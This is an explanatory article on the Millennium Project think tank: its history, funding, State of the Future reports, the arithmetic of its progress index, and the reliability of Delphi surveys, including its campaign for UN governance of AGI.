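# The Millennium Project's futures research and its campaign for international governance of AGI

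## The Millennium Project and the field of futures research

The Millennium Project is a non-profit think tank in Washington, D.C. The futurists Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon founded it in 1996. It gathers experts' judgements about long-range global problems and publishes them in surveys, scenarios and the *State of the Future* book series. Since about 2021 it has worked increasingly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that could handle most intellectual tasks as well as a person. It now campaigns for a United Nations convention and a UN agency to govern AGI.

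The Millennium Project is unrelated to the UN Millennium Project, an advisory group that Secretary-General Kofi Annan set up in 2002, under the economist Jeffrey Sachs, to work out how countries could meet the Millennium Development Goals on poverty, health and education. Glenn and Gordon's organisation is older, is still running and belongs to no government or UN department, although it developed among institutions close to the UN.

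### Origins and founders

Work started in 1991 with a preliminary study by the American Council for the United Nations University (UNU). The UNU is a UN research institution based in Tokyo, and the American Council was a private US association that supported it. Glenn was the Council's executive director from 1988 to 2007. According to the Millennium Project's own history, the UNU, the Smithsonian Institution and The Futures Group International, a consulting firm that Gordon had started, began a three-year feasibility study in 1992. More than 200 futurists and scholars from about 50 countries took part.

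The US Environmental Protection Agency paid for the first phase, in which the organisers looked for futurists around the world and tested a design on population and environmental questions. They then produced reports on research methods and Africa's long-range development with money from the UN Development Programme. UNESCO paid for the final phase, under the UNU's economics institute in Helsinki, and the final report came out in 1995.

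The Project opened formally the next year under the American Council. It moved to the World Federation of United Nations Associations in 2007 and became an independent charity in 2009, according to the Millennium Project's timeline for its Washington office. Both hosts were non-governmental, so although the UNU housed the feasibility study, the Project has never been an organ of the UN, the organisation it wants to carry out its proposals on AI. Glenn sent an academic mailing list an account of one of the Project's early studies, on the uses of history in writing scenarios. Nikolai Rozov, who passed the message on, thought the tie to the American Council put the Project closer to "mainstream liberal ideology" than many of the list's readers were.

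Glenn, born in 1945, trained in philosophy and education and still runs the Project. In 1972 he devised the futures wheel, a brainstorming exercise that futurists still use. A group writes an event in the middle of a page, puts its direct consequences in a ring around it, then adds a second ring for the consequences of those, and so on. The exercise helps people think beyond the first effect that comes to mind, but it doesn't produce probabilities.

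Gordon (1930–2024) was an engineer, and the more technical of the two. Cleghorn (2024) recounts in *Remembering Ted Gordon* that he helped start the non-profit Institute for the Future in 1968 and founded The Futures Group in 1971. In *A great gentle Giant has left us*, his long-time colleague Glenn credits him with more of the field's methods than anyone else in its history. Glenn was paying tribute to a friend, but Gordon's methods were numerous, and they include the online survey format and the index of global progress that the Project still relies on. Gordon worked on the analysis of the Project's AGI survey until his death at 93.

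### What futures research is

Futures research, or foresight, is the structured study of possible, probable and desirable futures, used to inform present decisions. The field has several origins. *Appendix A Futures Timeline*, a chronology in the repository of OCAD University in Toronto, includes Soviet state planning, the sociologist William Ogburn's 1933 work on social trends and technology, and the French philosopher Gaston Berger's *prospective* of the 1950s. The Project's own lineage traces back through the RAND Corporation, a research institute that grew out of US Air Force planning and became independent in 1948.

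RAND's analysts had to advise on weapons that would take a decade to build, for a kind of war that nobody had fought. Past data could not settle such questions, so they looked for disciplined ways to use expert judgement. One was the Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions, see the group's answers and reasons, usually without names, and may then revise their own answers. Long notes in *Ethical Markets welcomes Theodore J. Gordon to global Advisory Board* that Gordon did early research on the method as a RAND consultant. In 1964, he and the RAND philosopher Olaf Helmer published a large long-range forecast made with it. Another method was the scenario, a connected account of how a future could come about, written to explore consequences rather than to predict. Herman Kahn made scenarios famous at RAND with his studies of nuclear war.

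Futurists usually write several scenarios, and the difficulty of prediction is only one reason. Much of what will happen depends on choices people have not yet made, and a forecast can change those choices. If a warning of famine leads governments to store grain, the famine may never come, so a forecast can be useful even if it turns out to be false. Planners also need to know which plans would work under different conditions, which they cannot learn from a single best guess. The standard example is Shell, whose planners wrote scenarios in the early 1970s that included a sharp break in oil supply and had managers think through their response before the 1973 embargo.

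A drawback of this approach is that a set of scenarios running from disaster to success covers almost any outcome, so it is hard to show afterward that the writers were wrong. The Project's own AGI scenarios span such a range. Readers can judge whether such a set is coherent and whether it helped anyone make a decision, but they cannot score it as they would a weather forecast.

Some of the field's methods do use numbers. Gordon and Helmer's cross-impact analysis is a good example, because it tests whether experts' judgements fit together. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a severe drought at 40 per cent and the chance of food riots at 30 per cent, and says that riots would be 60 per cent likely if the drought came. The overall chance of riots must equal the chance with a drought and the chance without one, each weighted by how likely that case is:

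0.30 = (0.60 × 0.40) + (x × 0.60)

This gives x = 0.10, so the panel's estimates imply a 10 per cent chance of riots without a drought. If the members think that is far too low, they have to change at least one of their other estimates. The analyst uses a computer to do the same for dozens of events. The inputs are still opinions, however, and estimates that are consistent with each other can be wrong.

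Glenn and Gordon collected techniques of this kind in *Futures Research Methodology*, probably the Project's most widely used product outside its annual reports. The Millennium Project describes version 3.0 as a peer-reviewed, 1,300-page manual on 37 methods, and says about 1,000 universities and other institutions use it. The Project has been preparing a fourth version, which it expected to release in late 2025 or early 2026.

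### The Nodes

The Millennium Project finds most participants for its surveys and workshops through its Nodes. A Node is a national or regional group of people and institutions that recruits experts and translates and runs studies for the Project. Many Nodes are based in a university or a futurists' association. According to the Project's news pages, the Finland Futures Research Centre hosts the Helsinki Node and Franz Tamayo University hosts the one in Bolivia. Three regional networks link some of the Nodes, one each for Europe, South Asia, and the Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking countries.

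The Project formalized these relations after a planning meeting in 1996. Under the Millennium Project's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a Node takes the lead for a geographic area or a subject, chooses its own Chair and is responsible for the quality of its work, which must be apolitical. For a given study, the Node selects a regional panel, perhaps three people for each of the Project's subject areas. It translates the questionnaire if there is money, collects the answers, translates them into English and sends them to Washington. It may also start its own research.

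Online surveys have since removed much of this handling, but Nodes still recruit experts. At a planning meeting in Dubai in November 2023, the Millennium Project (2023) asked its Node Chairs to respond to survey requests and find relevant experts, to get reports translated and published, and to start projects with other Nodes. In return, it offered mostly access to its research and methods, contact with colleagues abroad and the prestige of the association, along with some income from local sales of its publications.

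The arrangement gives a very small office a reach that it could never afford on its own. It also means that Node Chairs choose the respondents, looking for knowledge and fresh thinking among people they know of or can find. The panel is not a random sample of any profession, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for its answers. Respondents may come from dozens of countries and still share an interest in futures research that most diplomats or AI engineers do not have.

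The Millennium Project's *Global Network of Futures Research Nodes* lists 72 Nodes in total, but its regional figures (26 in Europe, 12 in the Middle East and Africa, 11 in Latin America, 10 in Asia-Pacific and 5 in North America) add up to 64. Cause IQ's *Millennium Project Corporation*, a profile that draws on US tax filings, also gives 64 in its description of the Project, so the regional list may be old. "About 70" is a fair summary, though it counts groups that the Project recognises and does not show how many are active in any one year.

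### Money

Grants, commissioned studies and book sales have funded the Project. The Millennium Project's *Current and Previous Sponsors* lists about forty names, including General Motors, Shell, the Rockefeller Foundation, NATO, the World Bank and several governments. The US Army's Environmental Policy Institute was a sponsor for the longest period, from 1996 to 2011. Recent sponsors include the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the Dubai Future Foundation, a government body in the United Arab Emirates whose support is due to run to 2027.

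The Project's tax filings show that it has operated on small sums. Its 2012 return, available on Siviq, a website that reproduces the filings of US charities, lists revenue of $140,525 and spending of $326,819, almost half of which went to consultants. The Project's cash fell that year from about $253,000 to $42,000. It had two employees. Its largest item of earned income was $33,600 for a course in Azerbaijan, and book sales brought in $16,938. The same return shows that earlier years were better, with gifts and fees of about $346,000 in 2009, $876,000 in 2010 and $458,000 in 2011.

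By 2019 total revenue was down to $24,880, according to Cause IQ, and only $337 of it came from gifts and grants. For 2021, 2022 and 2023 the Project filed Form 990-N, an electronic postcard without detailed accounts. Under the IRS's *Who may file Form 990-N to satisfy their annual reporting requirement?*, a charity can generally use that form if its gross receipts are normally $50,000 or less, so the Project's receipts could have exceeded that amount in a single year.

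These figures cover the Washington corporation, not the whole network. Nodes can win their own grants, and under the memorandum the central office keeps only about 10 per cent of them as overhead. Much of the work costs the Project little or nothing, because survey experts give their time, a Polish foresight company hosts the website, and nearly 400 interns have worked in the Washington office since 1991. Even so, when the Project began studying how to govern AGI worldwide in these years, its central budget would not have paid one senior researcher's salary at a large think tank. The Project has applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on the long-term survival of humanity, for $1,076,250 over two years. The annual amount is more than twenty times the Project's 2019 revenue.

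### Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

The Project distinguishes three kinds of AI in its work. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is AI with a limited purpose, and the Project counts the generative AI of 2023 as ANI. The Project defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code and act autonomously on novel problems as well as or better than humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that sets its own goals beyond human control and understanding.

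Researchers dispute the boundary between ANI and AGI. The chatbots of 2023 could draft a contract, debug a program and explain a chemical reaction, a range that makes it hard to call their purpose limited. That year, the computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already an early, flawed form of AGI. Others replied that the models failed too often on unfamiliar problems and could not act for long without a person. The Project's own wording does not settle the matter. *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, a Millennium Project web page on its study, defines AGI as AI that "could match or exceed human performance across most cognitive domains". This definition covers breadth but leaves out autonomy and the editing of code. A system with expert knowledge in every field that acted only on request could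 meet it and still fall short of the longer definition. The difference may be tolerable in a survey, but a treaty that required a licence for AGI would have to specify which definition applies, since developers would have an incentive to argue that their system was still narrow.

The Project's definition of ASI is also unusual because it includes the loss of human control. Most writers follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom and define superintelligence by ability, as an intellect that far exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Under the Project's definition, a highly capable machine that remained under human control would not count as ASI. Humans therefore cannot, by definition, govern ASI once it exists, so any rules have to apply at the AGI stage. The definition does not establish whether AGI would turn into ASI, or how quickly.

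### Existential-risk research

A second group of scholars has studied advanced AI as part of existential-risk research. They study threats that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects, as opposed to terrible but recoverable disasters, and ask how likely each threat is, how to reduce it and how much effort it deserves. Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control are among their main concerns. Bostrom gave the subject much of its vocabulary in a 2002 paper and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge is another important academic centre, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley has concentrated on AI since the early 2000s. The Future of Life Institute, which sponsored the Project in 2022, also belongs to this community,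 so the two fields had some contact by the time the Project took up AGI.

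## The State of the Future reports and the index of global progress

The Millennium Project published its first *State of the Future* report in 1997, and 19 editions had appeared by 2017. The series was annual at first, but the twentieth edition, *State of the Future 20.0*, did not appear until September 2024. It is about 500 pages long.

Most of the book's recurring content is essays on 15 Global Challenges and an index of world progress. The Project adds its recent special studies. The 2024 edition has a chapter on governing AGI, which reprints an expert consultation and a survey from 2023. Other chapters cover UN reform, robots in 2050 and hopeful futures for 2045.

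### The 15 Global Challenges

The Project words each challenge as a question, such as "How can everyone have sufficient clean water without conflict?" The others concern climate change and sustainable development, population and resources, democracy, foresight in decision-making, information technology and AI, the gap between rich and poor, disease, education, conflict and terrorism, the status of women, organised crime, energy, science and technology, and ethics in global decisions. The essay on each challenge has an overview, recommended actions and notes on the world's regions.

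For the 2024 edition, more than 30 experts reviewed the drafts, the Node chairs sent regional updates and over 50 interns supplied data, according to the Millennium Project's *15 Global Challenges*. The staff also used AI tools to refine the text. The Millennium Project describes all 15 challenges as equally important. That is a reasonable warning against ignoring any of them, but it gives little help to a government that can work on only three or four.

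*Global Challenge 2*, on clean water, is typical of these essays. Its overview reports that water tables are falling on every continent, about 40 per cent of humanity depends on watersheds that other countries control, and 1.7 billion people drink from sources contaminated with faeces. It also reports that over 90 per cent of people now have access to an "improved" water source, up from 76 per cent in 1990, although only 75 per cent have water that is safe to drink. The Project then recommends 18 actions, from cheaper desalination and drip irrigation to growing meat without animals and putting solar panels over canals, but doesn't rank them or estimate their costs.

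The evidence is harder to judge because the Project gives no source for most of its global figures, though it credits a few others, such as UNESCO's estimate that Brazil wastes nearly 40 per cent of its treated water. Some of the information is out of date. The essay puts China's share of world population at 22 per cent and India's at 17.8 per cent, but India overtook China in 2023. It also describes Ethiopia's Gibe III dam, which opened in 2016, as under construction. *Global Challenge 2* (2023) stated that "nearly half" of humanity relied on water from outside its own country, while the later text gives "about 40%" without explaining the change. The essay is a useful introduction, but readers who want to rely on a particular number have to look for its source.

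### Who reads the reports

Most of the public evidence about readers consists of endorsements. Calof and Smith (2018) open their *Foresight* review, *State of the future V19 and the global futures system*, with praise from former UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon, former Chilean president Eduardo Frei and a NATO official, which they treat as a sign of the report's impact. They also planned to recommend the Project's website to their students and clients.

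The Millennium Project (2024) quotes endorsements of the 2024 edition from Koo Yun-cheol, a South Korean minister who wanted it as a textbook for international relations courses, and Jehangir Khan, Secretary-General of the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly. The Council, a body of former Assembly presidents, convened an expert panel on AGI the following year. These endorsements show that the Project can reach senior people, but not that anyone made a different decision after reading the report.

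### How the index works

Gordon developed the State of the Future Index (SOFI) in 2000 to show whether the overall outlook for the world is improving. Gordon, Hughes and colleagues (2010) explain its arithmetic most fully in *Producing state of the future indexes using the international futures model*. They built the index into International Futures, a computer model of 183 countries at the University of Denver.

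The Project first chooses the index's variables in consultation with international panels. The Millennium Project's *State of the Future Index* lists 29 for the current version, which looks ahead to 2035. Seven are economic, six concern health and population, seven are environmental, and nine are social or political. They include income per person, infant mortality, forest area, the number of armed conflicts and the share of people who use the internet. The Project must also decide whether a rise or a fall in each variable counts as progress. Most governments would welcome slower population growth, but Gordon and colleagues point out that South Korea was worried about its shrinking population.

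Analysts next collect past values, usually for twice as many years as the outlook covers, so a ten-year outlook needs 20 years of data. Much of this data is missing for individual countries. When the Project tested 24 variables in 30 countries in 2009, it found only 57 per cent of the figures. It estimated the rest by drawing lines between known years, fitting curves, applying the pattern of a similar country and using statistical relations among the variables.

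The analysts project each variable by fitting a curve to its past values and extending it. The extended curve doesn't account for future wars, inventions or policy changes, which can be added with Gordon's method, trend impact analysis. Experts name events that could change the trend and estimate how likely each is and how large its effect would be. A computer then runs many combinations of these events to produce a range of outcomes.

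The Project also asks experts for the best and worst plausible value of each variable at the end of the period, and for a weight for its importance. It collected these judgements for the 2030 index in early 2022 with a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can change their answers until it closes. According to Gordon and colleagues, if past or projected data go beyond the experts' limits, the analysts use the more extreme figure.

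The limits make it possible to add up years of life, tonnes and percentages. Each value becomes a position on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best):

scaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

The analysts multiply each scaled value by its weight and add the results to get a total for the year. They divide that total by a reference year's total, so the index is 1.00 in the reference year and a figure above 1.00 means improvement.

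### An illustration with three variables

The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic. The reference year is 2025.

| Variable | Worst | Best | 2025 | 2035 | Scaled 2025 | Scaled 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 70 | 80 | 73 | 76 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Internet users (% of people) | 50 | 100 | 70 | 85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Armed conflicts (number) | 80 | 30 | 50 | 65 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

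If every variable has a weight of 1, the total rises from 1.30 to 1.60, and the index for 2035 is 1.60 / 1.30 = 1.23, which means the world is getting better. If the panel thinks peace matters three times as much as either of the other variables, the same projections give totals of 2.50 and 2.20 and an index of 0.88, which means the world is getting worse. The result changes from improvement to decline at a peace weight of 2, where both totals are 1.90 and the index stays at 1.00.

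The experts' actual weights have differed much less than this. In the set that Gordon and colleagues published, the lowest was 5.97, for the HIV infection rate, and the highest was 8.63, for research spending, only about 45 per cent more. Giving conflict 1.45 times the weight of the other variables in the example would still leave the index at about 1.11. The choice of variables may therefore matter more than the weights. If the panel added refugees to the example and their number followed the same path as conflict, the effect would be the same as doubling the weight on conflict. The actual index includes conflicts, terrorism and refugees as separate variables, as well as several measures of health that tend to rise together.

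The best and worst values also affect the index. In a two-variable example from Gordon and colleagues, life expectancy rises from 77 to 80 years (4 per cent) and income per person from $8,500 to $9,000 (6 per cent). The index rises from 1.00 to 1.69, because the best and worst values are close together and the starting total is low. Together with the weights, these values also determine how much a change in one variable counts against a change in another, and no expert was asked to approve those trade-offs. With the published figures, one more year of life expectancy adds as much to a country's score as a rise of 1.2 percentage points in internet use.

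The better-known Human Development Index, from the UN Development Programme, avoids some of these problems by covering only health, education and income, which it weights equally. Gordon's index adds the environment, corruption, freedom and a forecast, but each addition requires another judgement about how much weight to give it.

### What is improving and what is getting worse

In its 2015–16, 2017 and 2024 editions, the Project found that humanity was winning more than it was losing, but that the losses were very serious. The full 2017 lists, reproduced by Calof and Smith, have 18 variables on the winning side and 11 under "losing or no progress". The gains included income, poverty, literacy, life expectancy, infant mortality and women in parliaments. The second list included greenhouse gases, forests, fresh water, unemployment, inequality, terrorism and corruption. The Project expected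 the index's rate of improvement to slow to 1.14 per cent for the coming decade, from 3.14 per cent for 1990 to 2017, and mostly blamed the slow recovery from the 2008 financial crisis.

The 2024 results are similar. The Millennium Project reports progress in education, poverty, infant mortality, access to water, health, internet use and women in parliaments. It reports decline or stagnation in press freedom, internal conflicts, organised crime, employment, corruption, information warfare and global warming. Organised crime and information warfare aren't among the index's 29 variables, so part of this list must come from the Project's wider reading of events rather than the index.

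According to the executive summary of The Millennium Project's *State of the Future*, income per person grew from $2,588 in 1980 to $13,840 in 2024. These appear to be current dollars, and US consumer prices nearly quadrupled over the same years, so most of the fivefold increase is inflation. The summary's other long-run comparisons, such as the rise in life expectancy from a little over 60 years to a little over 73, are not affected by inflation.

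A larger problem is that the index adds gains and losses together, so more internet users can offset fewer forests. This is acceptable if the losses are limited and reversible, but misleading if one of them, such as a badly disrupted climate, would eventually undo the gains. The Project addresses this in its text by calling the losses "very serious", but the index cannot reflect how serious they are.

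### How past projections fared

Many of the forecasts in the series are too vague to check. In the water essay, the Project wrote that half the world could be living with water scarcity by 2025, five years earlier than it had expected, but it did not define scarcity. The hydrologists Mesfin Mekonnen and Arjen Hoekstra estimated in 2016 that about four billion people already faced severe scarcity for at least one month a year, and half a billion all year round. The forecast had therefore come true before 2025 if one month a year counts as scarcity, but was far from true if scarcity has to last all year.

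The Millennium Project forecast internet use well. In an earlier version of *Global Challenge 6*, on information technology, the Project expected 5.3 billion users by 2023. The 2024 version gives both 5.35 billion and 5.44 billion for April 2024. However, the success looks more like Cisco's than the Project's, because the network equipment company had published the same figure for 2023 in 2020.

The country projections that Gordon and colleagues made with the Denver model are a harder test. With 2005 set at 1.00, they projected that by 2020 the index would reach 1.102 for Yemen, 1.072 for Venezuela and 1.061 for Vietnam. Yemen has been at war since 2014, and in 2024 the Project named it among the countries with internal wars. Venezuela lost most of its economic output after 2013, and millions of people left. Vietnam, which had the lowest projection of the three, had one of the faster-growing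 economies in Asia. The ranking of these three countries was plainly wrong, but only a recalculation with actual 2020 data would show the size of the error, and even Yemen may have gained on a few variables, such as internet use.

Gordon and colleagues had acknowledged the reason in advance, which was that the model's projections did not allow for events that might change the trends, and anyone who wanted trend impact analysis had to do it separately. The model also supplied index forecasts for the 2008, 2010 and 2011 editions of the series, according to *The Millennium Project*, a web page of the Pardee Center, the Denver institute that runs the model.

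The pandemic exposed the same weakness at the global level. South Asia Foresight's *State of the Future 20.0*, a sympathetic commentary, credits the Project with warning of a pandemic in its 1997 report. Yet the Project found that the curve for its 2035 index was noticeably lower than the one for its 2030 index, which was calculated from data that predated COVID-19. Because the baseline numbers had not included the danger, someone who read the text in 2019 would have been better prepared than someone who looked only at the graph.

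### Reviews, criticisms and the Project's defence

Published reviews have been friendly, and some came from people close to the work. Halal (2013), in *2012 State of the Future*, called that edition a "veritable encyclopedia of sound foresight" and disclosed that he had taken part in the Project since its founding. He also warned that the full study was a "labyrinthine complex" of 10,000 pages and called the need for editors to check it all for accuracy "awesome". The errors in the water essay suggest that his concern about accuracy was justified. Calof and Smith likewise admired the breadth of the 2017 edition but thought its volume might intimidate newcomers. Neither review compares earlier forecasts with what happened, which is surprising for a series that was by then well over a decade old.

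The Millennium Project acknowledges that calculating the index involves many subjective decisions, that its apparent precision "should not be mistaken for accuracy", and that progress in one area can hide losses in another. It defends the index as a way to compare policies and set priorities, and maintains that the index "is not a projection". However, in the executive summary of the 2024 edition, the Project uses the index to argue that the human condition will be better in 2035 if trends continue, which is a conditional projection.

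To show the value of cleaner energy, the Project removed energy efficiency and renewable energy from the index one at a time and found that the outlook weakened each time. But removing any fast-improving variable from such a sum tends to weaken the result. The test shows that those variables are rising, but not whether a policy to raise them further would help or harm the other 27. To learn that, analysts have to estimate the side effects themselves or use a model that links the variables, such as the one in Denver.

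The global results include few probabilities, even though Gordon designed trend impact analysis to produce them. The Project has used that method in many earlier calculations and in a 2021 index for Azerbaijan, but it describes the trajectories to 2035 as best-fit curves. Some of these curves end above the average "best" value from its expert panel, and the Project concludes that the panel was too pessimistic. The curves could just as easily be too optimistic, and a published range would have helped readers judge how much confidence to place in the curves or the panel's estimates.

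### How AI and AGI entered the series

AI was a minor subject in the series a decade ago. The 2015–16 edition covered its effect on employment over the next 35 years, along with those of synthetic biology and nanotechnology, according to The Millennium Project (2015). None of the 15 challenges had AI in its title. The sixth was "global convergence of information communication technologies", according to a commentary on that edition in The Conversation. The 2017 edition included scenarios for work and technology in 2050. The Project later added "machine intelligence" to the sixth challenge and then changed that to "artificial intelligence".

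By 2024 AGI governance had its own chapter, and the Project called it possibly "the most complex, difficult management problem humanity has ever faced". *Global Challenge 6* begins its recommended actions with a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI, meant to lead to a treaty and an international agency. The urgency varies within the edition and its publicity. The executive summary says AGI could arrive "within this decade", the essay on information technology says some people think it could arrive within five years, and the press release says humanity has perhaps "just three years to get it right".

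The Project sometimes blurs its own distinction between narrow and general AI. The same essay puts worldwide investment in AGI at $200 billion by 2025. Goldman Sachs published that figure in 2023 as a forecast for all AI investment, most of which would count as narrow AI under the Project's definitions.

None of the 29 variables in the index measures AI, so the index would reflect AGI only after it had changed employment, income, conflict or another variable. The projections to 2035 extend trends from a period without AGI. The improvement they show therefore assumes that AGI, the main subject of the book's third chapter, either doesn't arrive by 2035 or makes little difference. Because there is no historical data on AGI to extrapolate, the Project had to study it through expert judgement, gathered mainly through interviews and the Real-Time Delphi.

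## How a Real-Time Delphi survey works and how reliable Delphi surveys are

The Delphi survey grew out of doubts at RAND about committees, where experts may give way to the loudest speaker or be reluctant to drop a position they have taken in front of colleagues. Olaf Helmer, Nicholas Rescher, Norman Dalkey and others looked for a way to let experts exchange arguments without meeting. Gordon (2016) recalls in *The Delphi Method*, his chapter in the Project's methods manual, that RAND researchers had already combined the tips of several horse-racing experts to see whether the combination could beat any one of them. They could check the answer within a day.

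### The classic survey

Rowe and Wright's *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001) lists four defining features of a Delphi survey. Panelists fill in questionnaires alone and anonymously, so that they judge an idea on its merits and not by the status of the person behind it. They answer in rounds, which lets them change their minds without losing face. Between rounds, the organisers give them controlled feedback, a summary of everyone's answers, which keeps the most talkative members from dominating. The organisers then take the mean or median of the last round as the group's answer, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement.

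Gordon's example is a forecast of the first human landing on Mars. In the first round, each expert gives a date. In the second, the panelists see the range of dates, and those with the earliest and latest dates reconsider and give their reasons. For example, a panelist might expect a late landing because robots can do the work more cheaply. The organisers condense these reasons into plain wording, so that good writers have no advantage, and send them out in the third round with the new group date. Another panelist might then object that only people could build habitats for later settlers. In the fourth round, the panelists see these replies and give their final dates.

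The organisers strongly influence this process because they shorten the arguments and usually write the questions. In the fullest version of the method, the panel first holds an open round to decide which issues matter, but Rowe and Wright note that most organisers skip it to save effort.

Gordon and Helmer's 1964 long-range forecast had 82 panelists, including the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke. Looking back, Gordon counts oral contraceptives, organ transplants and automatic translation among its successes. The failed forecasts include controlled nuclear fusion, limited weather control, a crewed Mars landing and a world population below six billion in 2000. His review, which he calls cursory, only lists examples, so it can't give a success rate.

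### The survey without rounds

A survey with several rounds can take months. In 2006, Gordon and Pease described a faster version in *RT Delphi*. In a Real-Time Delphi, the online questionnaire shows participants the group's current average or median for each question and the reasons people have given. Participants can return to revise their answers as often as they like. The Millennium Project first ran such surveys on a website that Gordon built, and now uses HalnyX 2.0, a platform from the foresight company 4CF.

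In an invented example, Wanjiru, an economist in Nairobi, joins a survey on world unemployment in 2050. Nine people have already answered, with an average of 30 per cent. She enters 10 per cent, and the average on the screen falls to 28. She explains that people in poor countries can rarely afford to be unemployed, so they take informal work instead. She also reads the others' reasons, most of which are about robots.

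A week later she comes back. Forty people have now answered, the average is 24 per cent, and her own answer is still 10. A new comment argues that software will soon do the office jobs that Kenyan graduates hope for. She finds this convincing and raises her answer to 15, which moves the average by about a tenth of a point. She might also have raised it because she felt uncomfortable so far from everyone else, and the organisers couldn't tell the difference from the change alone.

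A Real-Time Delphi mainly saves time, which is especially useful for a small office with a worldwide network. Participants in any time zone can answer when it suits them, and the organisers don't have to prepare and send out new questionnaires.

The main drawback of a Real-Time Delphi is that panelists no longer react to the same information. The first person to answer sees no group result, while the three-hundredth sees an average of 299 answers. A reader commenting on i2Insights' *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) calls this important and seldom discussed. If enthusiasts for a technology answer first, their average may anchor everyone who answers later.

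Participants in a Real-Time Delphi may also answer on the first day and never return, and their answers still count fully in the final average. Classic surveys lose panelists between rounds too, but those who remain have at least seen the others' arguments. If most people in a Real-Time Delphi answer only once, the survey is close to an ordinary opinion poll that shows participants the results so far. The share of participants who came back and revised an answer is therefore one of the most useful figures organisers can publish.

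Gordon (2007) tested the format on a Millennium Project study of energy scenarios, in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, and judged that it produced information as rich as the slower method would have. He was assessing his own invention, but a 2011 comparison by Tobias Gnatzy and colleagues also found that the two formats gave similar results. Neither finding shows that the forecasts were accurate.

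### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from experiments with the classic Delphi survey. Rowe and Wright reviewed these experiments in 1999 and summarised them in their 2001 chapter. They compared Delphi groups with ordinary meetings and with "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and the researcher averages their answers. Any advantage Delphi has over a statistical group has to come from the feedback and revision.

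Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one. Two studies found no clear difference, and in another the result depended on the task. Compared with statistical groups, Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. However, accuracy improved significantly over the rounds in only five of those 12 studies, and two of the five may have used the same data. The other seven gave Delphi qualified support, for example because it did better on most questions but not all.

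These tallies count studies and do not measure how large the gain is. A later experiment suggests that the gain may be small. In 2011, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong had 227 people estimate percentages for ten factual questions. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages, but across all ten questions they were not significantly better than groups that met face to face.

The experiments are also hard to apply to a question about 2050. Many used students, and some used factual questions with answers in reference books, such as the diameter of Jupiter. One study in the review found that Delphi groups became more accurate over the rounds about when an event would happen, but not about whether it would. Another found Delphi better than meetings on almanac questions and worse on forecasts. The panels were small too. Rowe and Wright recommend between five and 20 experts, while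 the Project's panels often have hundreds.

### The panel and the pull of the average

Expertise seems to help Delphi groups, although the evidence is thin. In a 1971 experiment, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own field and less accurate on other questions. Students forecasting college football games gained more from the method when they knew more about the teams. However, Rowe and Wright point out that research on forecasting in general suggests experts are better at describing the present than at predicting change.

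Finding experts is difficult. Gordon warns that an organiser who relies on panelists to recommend other panelists may end up with a clique. He suggests making a table of the skills a study needs and marking which people have each one. Many organisers also ask panelists to rate their own expertise. Rowe and Wright found that these ratings had a little validity in some studies, but in more studies they had no relation to actual knowledge.

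Even good panelists may move toward the average simply because it is the average. Suppose four people answer 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent, and the true figure is 6. The mean is 25. If each person moves halfway to the mean, the answers become 17.5, 22.5, 27.5 and 32.5. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, so the panel appears to agree much more, but the mean is still 25. The mean improves only if those who know more keep their answers while the others move. If the first person stays at 10, for example, the mean falls to about 23.

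The kind of feedback panelists get affects whether their revised answers are more accurate. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panelists only the group's averages, some only other people's reasons, and some no feedback at all. Those who saw reasons changed their answers less often, but their changes tended to be toward the truth, and their accuracy improved the most. In other experiments, people who answered again without feedback did at least as well as Delphi panelists. A Real-Time Delphi shows both the average and the reasons, so a participant in a hurry can look at the average and skip the reasons.

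Harold Sackman, a RAND researcher, had been much harsher in the 1970s. In *Delphi Critique*, he argued that laypeople and experts usually gave indistinguishable results, and that the method produced "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Helmer called this a vituperative attack based mostly on misconceptions. The later experiments support Sackman's worry about feedback that consists only of averages, but not his wider view that Delphi has little to offer.

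### What counts as consensus

*The Delphi method*, in OTexts' forecasting textbook, defines consensus as the point when the spread of answers has shrunk to a satisfactory level, which leaves the organisers to decide what is satisfactory. When Ivan Diamond and colleagues reviewed 100 Delphi studies in 2014, the most common definition was a percentage of panelists who agreed, and the median threshold was 75 per cent. On rating scales, researchers often use the interquartile range, which is the range covered by the middle half of the answers. A typical limit is one point on a five-point scale or two on a ten-point scale.

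A small difference in the consensus threshold can change the result. If 72 of 100 panelists support a proposal, there is consensus at a threshold of 70 per cent but not at 75. Organisers therefore need to set the threshold before they see the answers. They also need to report who left, because support can rise to 75 per cent when dissenters lose patience and leave.

Rowe and Wright prefer to stop when answers become stable, even if they are far apart. If two groups have good reasons for different forecasts, that disagreement is a finding, and more rounds might only pressure one group into giving in. Murray Turoff, an early developer of computer-based Delphi, went further and designed his "policy Delphi" to bring out the strongest opposing views on an issue. Gordon also thinks a Delphi is valuable mainly for the ideas and arguments it generates, whether or not the panel agrees.

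### Forecasts and recommendations

Gordon divides Delphi questions into three types, which ask what will happen, what ought to happen, and how to bring it about. Each type requires different knowledge. An engineer may be a good judge of when a machine will work, but has no special authority on whether society should want it and may know little about what a parliament would pass.

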